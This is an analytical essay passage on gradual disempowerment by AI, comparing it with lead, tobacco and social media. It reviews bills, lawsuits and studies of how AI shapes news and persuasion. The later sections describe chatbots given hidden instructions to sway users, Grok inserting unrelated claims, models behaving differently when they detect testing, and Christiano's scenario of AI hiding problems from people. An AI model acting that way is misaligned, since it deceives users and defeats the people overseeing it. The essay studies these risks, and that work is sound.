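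In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that slows the process, such as strikes, riots and new laws. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but Parliament made the offence punishable by death and the machines spread. Farm labourers had more success against threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI.

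This criticism is fair, and it suggests that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely. But these groups were defending their livelihoods, so each member had a lot to lose. A citizen's share of influence over a government is tiny, and if Mancur Olson's argument is right, few people will organize to protect it. Protesters might accept generous payments for lost jobs while their influence kept shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues add that police forces with advanced AI could predict and break up protests. Jedlička also expects an opposing bloc of workers and firms that depend on AI, much as the city of Asbest depends on its mine. He concedes that past escapes may reflect survivorship bias, since only societies that avoided ruin can look back on how they did it.

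### Would a warning shot help?

Some AI safety researchers hope for a warning shot, a failure serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Christiano points out that if companies are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones. In Kasirzadeh's account, there might be no sudden event before the collapse itself.

A warning shot might also draw attention to the wrong problem. If an AI agent shut down a city's power supply, officials would probably demand better security and stricter tests of AI models. Both would be sensible, but neither would affect a benefits office where the software works as intended but the staff can no longer explain its decisions. After the Bayway deaths, officials likewise made the lead additive safer to handle but did nothing about the lead in car exhaust. Sahoo argues that visible crises also take money and analysts away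 from slow problems. This is plausible, but he again supports it only with a model.

A long record can also attract public attention, as the ozone measurements did. A government could count how often its officials overrule AI recommendations and report any steep fall over ten years. A fall could mean that officials were checking less carefully or that the system had improved. To find out which, an agency could insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations and see how many its officials catch.

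### Assessments, bills and a lawsuit

International assessments cover part of the measurement step. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like the 1964 committee on smoking, they reviewed the evidence without recommending policies. They discuss risks to human autonomy, but the research available to them mostly concerns individual users. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is to report every year. Unlike the ozone assessments, the work of these two bodies is not backed by a treaty.

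Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models, by early December 2026. None is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
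- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the FDA approves drugs.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

These proposals address the decision step and would let officials act before anyone has counted victims, which governments seldom did in the historical cases. But they mainly concern whether a model is dangerous. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every model could pass its tests and do what its users asked, and people would still lose influence because they had handed over so many tasks. Liability for unintended actions would not cover that loss either. A limit on capability growth comes closest to addressing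 it, because it could lengthen the doubling time d. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and in that time developers might replace their leading models several times.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Private parties can sue under the state's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show for a future harm. The challengers to the asbestos rule lost for a similar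 reason the same month. But if the case reaches discovery, it could uncover internal research, as the tobacco suits did.

The assessments, the bills and the suit would not create a regular measurement of how much influence people have over institutions, and they leave open which decisions must stay with people. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further on the second point by requiring that people be able to oversee and override AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. But an official can satisfy such a rule by approving whatever the software proposes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards doing this.

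Recovery gets the least attention. As Transformer describes them, none of the three proposals would require a tax office to keep enough trained clerks to manage without its software. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone loses income and power to countries that don't.

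## When the technology shapes the information that correction depends on

A tax office can go back to human clerks only if somebody notices that its software is failing. In the historical cases, scientists, reporters and lawyers did the noticing. Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment think that AI could make all of them worse at it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past corrections relied on researchers, a press and courts that the harmful product did not itself alter.
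2. AI systems increasingly select, write and summarize what people read.
3. AI could therefore weaken the means by which people notice its own effects.

A technology can carry most of what people hear without hiding its own faults, so these premises alone don't establish the conclusion. People used telephones to complain about telephone companies. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect AI to hide problems. He argues that trial and error will improve AI's ability to persuade people faster than its ability to help them work out what is true, because persuasion is much easier to measure. A government that used AI to make its laws look effective might at first get better laws, but Christiano expects that the software would eventually make them look effective by "undermining our ability to actually perceive problems". This could happen without anyone intending it,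 because voters are as content when they never hear of a problem as when it has been solved.

### Products that altered the evidence before AI

The first premise is too strong, because lead and tobacco both affected the people and institutions that had to judge them. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. They included voters, journalists and officials. Lead also got into Robert Kehoe's laboratory and raised his readings. But lead exposure did not make anyone view lead more favorably, and Clair Patterson could keep lead out of his samples by using a clean room.

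Tobacco money pushed press coverage in one direction, toward less criticism of cigarettes. Okie reported in *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* that in the mid-1980s the Ladies' Home Journal commissioned an article on women's health and cut every reference to smoking. The New Republic commissioned an article about the influence of cigarette advertising on the press, then decided not to print it. The editors denied that advertising influenced these decisions, and any single decision can have another explanation.

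A larger sample gives a better test. Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, examined 99 American magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. They estimated how likely a magazine was to publish an article on the risks of smoking in a given year:

| | Without cigarette advertisements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| All magazines | 11.9% | 8.3% |
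| Women's magazines | 11.7% | 5.0% |

The gap for all magazines could have been due to chance, but the gap for women's magazines was too large to be. Over 25 years, the gap for women's magazines amounts to about three years with an article versus about one. Coverage also fell as a magazine's dependence on cigarette advertising rose. A magazine that got the average share of its advertising revenue from cigarettes, 6%, was 38% less likely to run an article than one that got none.

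The size of the effect on women's magazines is uncertain. The raw figures imply that carrying the advertisements cut the odds of coverage to about 0.4 times their usual level. After Warner and colleagues adjusted for other influences, the estimate was 0.13, with a range from 0.02 to 0.69. Cigarette companies may also have preferred magazines that had little interest in health. But in a survey of 57 magazines described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Magazines Hesitate to Accept Antismoking Ads*, advertising managers at more than 60% of those that took tobacco advertising admitted they worried about losing it if they ran an antismoking advertisement.

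This probably mattered to smokers, because the rate at which Americans quit rose and fell with news coverage of smoking and health from 1950 to the early 1980s. But the tobacco companies never controlled the whole press. Reader's Digest, which refused cigarette advertising, told its millions of readers about the link with cancer in 1952, and medical journals kept publishing the research. Past corrections therefore relied on institutions that the product had only partly changed.

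### What is new about AI

AI companies can put the same financial pressure on the press. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, licensed its articles to OpenAI in a deal that the Journal said could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers, including the New York Times, have sued OpenAI instead. Researchers could repeat the magazine study by comparing how publishers covered AI before and after they signed such deals.

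AI can also contaminate researchers' instruments, as lead did. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that answers online surveys as a person would. It passed 99.8% of the checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated answers. A survey about the effects of AI could therefore record AI-generated answers as people's opinions.

Beyond these differences of degree, chatbots differ from cigarettes in kind because a chatbot writes its own answer when someone asks whether chatbots do harm. Warner and colleagues could count magazine articles in a library because every copy of a magazine was the same. A chatbot answers in private, and its answers vary with the user and the day. Outsiders have no archive of what it told people last year.

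### How much people read through AI

A small but growing share of people used AI chatbots for news in 2025. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 countries and territories that year, 7% of people did so each week, as did 15% of those under 25. Many more people saw AI-written answers in search results. In a separate six-country survey by the institute, 54% had seen one in the past week.

These answers can replace the articles they summarize. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Some of the gap may exist because summaries appear more often for simple questions. If the summaries caused even half of the gap, news sites would lose a good part of the visitors whose traffic helps fund their reporting.

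AI also writes some news articles. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9% as at least partly AI-written. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI.

The summaries contain many mistakes. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models may do better, and these errors did not favour AI companies in particular.

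Voters who rely on AI summaries cannot demand action on a harm that the summaries leave out. Officials also get information through AI. The British government, for example, has built a tool called Consult that sorts the public's responses to policy proposals.

### Can a chatbot change what people believe?

Chatbots can persuade people who argue with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

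The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, many of which were wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Instructing a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download was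 as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a government or campaign would not need a leading AI company's cooperation.

Those participants had been paid to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in ordinary use. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

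Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden persuasion shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by about 21.

One reason for the weak result is that many people never heard the argument. The hidden instructions raised the share who heard it by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

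0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People still noticed them. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they trusted it and used it about as much as the others did. Cruder attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and news outlets soon reported it.

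The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily turn public opinion by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that people seldom raise politics with a chatbot. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. But the assistant in the experiment added arguments, and correction could also fail because an assistant leaves information out. If someone asks about the effects of chatbots and the answer omits the worrying studies, there is no odd remark for them to notice. The experiment also did not test a model that its developer had trained to persuade.

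### Social media as a precedent

Social media companies have chosen what billions of people see for well over a decade, and critics say they have done slow, diffuse harm to young people's mental health. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt reply that such averages hide a larger effect on girls and heavy users of social media. They also point out that teenage depression rose in several countries after about 2012, when smartphones became common.

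Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, so Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet have it. Its arrival worsened students' scores on a mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence of cause than a survey gives, but it concerns college students using a much simpler site than today's Instagram.

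A US National Academies of Sciences committee reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though the committee saw potential for both harm and benefit. According to Georgia Tech, where committee member Munmun De Choudhury teaches, several of the report's recommendations later appeared in a legal settlement with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

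Meta's own research played a large part in that settlement. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents that included a slide reading "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such concerns. According to a court filing made public in November 2025, Meta also ran a study in 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and then stopped the project. Meta says the method was flawed, and it may have been, because people who know they are taking a break may expect to feel better. But outsiders could not judge the study until lawyers obtained the records, as with the asbestos companies' experiments on mice.

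Juries began to decide these cases in 2026. Meta lost a case in New Mexico on 24 March, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). In August the New Mexico case led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion, according to the privacy group EPIC.

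Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Users under 18 would have a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift (Ruwitch, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Meta denied the states' allegations, and the agreement still needed the judge's approval. It leaves thousands of suits by individuals and school districts unresolved.

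The social media precedent is fairly encouraging. Twenge gave a prominent warning in 2017, and Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts in December 2025. The first major restriction thus came eight years after the warning, compared with 26 to 48 years for lead, cigarettes, asbestos and climate change. Nobody yet knows how far the restrictions will reduce the harm. But the companies, which controlled much of what people read, did not stop reporters, legislators or juries from acting against them.

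The states acted largely on evidence from insiders. Besides Haugen's leak, they had testimony from Arturo Béjar, who had worked at Meta. He said its internal studies showed that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly admitted. A company that used AI for most of its research would have fewer employees who could come forward.

### Reasons to expect that people will notice

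AI can help to detect harm as well as hide it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which would take a person about twelve years to read at one a minute, forty hours a week. Chatbots can also persuade people to give up mistaken beliefs. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. These uses depend on somebody choosing to look for problems, and software that shares an assistant's blind spots may miss the same ones.

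It is also harder to bend many competing systems than a single source. Suppose there are five assistants, and each independently has a 20% chance of leaving out the evidence about some harm. The chance that all five leave it out is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. If all five learned from the same material and fail together, the chance is still 20%. Real models fall somewhere in between. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Competition also protects researchers, who can compare assistants, better than it protects a person who uses only one.

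The public is already worried about AI, which was not true of leaded gasoline in 1930. In 2025 Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. AI has therefore probably not made people complacent about its risks so far. The polling is weaker evidence about the future, because in Christiano's scenario many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong and push for reform, but mostly in the wrong places. People need measurements to direct their concern at a particular cause.

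### Protecting independent measurement

Researchers have lost some access to company data and gained some by law. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let reporters and academics see which posts were spreading. Since October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

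The American settlement would give an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information. But the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, as Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Tech Policy Press. That would prevent other scientists from checking the auditor's conclusions. The settlement would also create a research foundation, and CyberInsider reports that Meta will supply it with data from users who agree to share them. These volunteers may not be typical. If 10% of teenagers are badly affected and they are half as likely as the others to volunteer, only about 5% of the foundation's sample will be badly affected. A random sample would avoid this problem, and removing names and setting strict privacy rules would protect the users' privacy.

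Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders audit chatbots' answers. A university could put the same thousand questions to every major assistant each month, including questions about the harms of AI, and publish the replies. This would create the archive that is now missing and could reveal omissions as well as added arguments. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so auditors would also need real conversations donated by users.

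Records made before AI spread are valuable because nobody can produce them later. Braghieri and colleagues could measure Facebook's effect only because a twice-yearly survey of college students' health was already under way when the site appeared. Some of the equivalent records for AI have already ended. Robyn Speer, who maintained a widely used database of word frequencies, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI-written text had made the web an unreliable sample of human language. The database's counts run to about 2021 and can still serve as a baseline.

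Other baselines can still be collected, though doing so is expensive. Statistical agencies could keep some surveys face to face, so that they know a person is answering. Courts, schools and benefits offices that have not yet adopted AI could record, for a sample of decisions, how long staff take, what reasons they give and how often appeals succeed.
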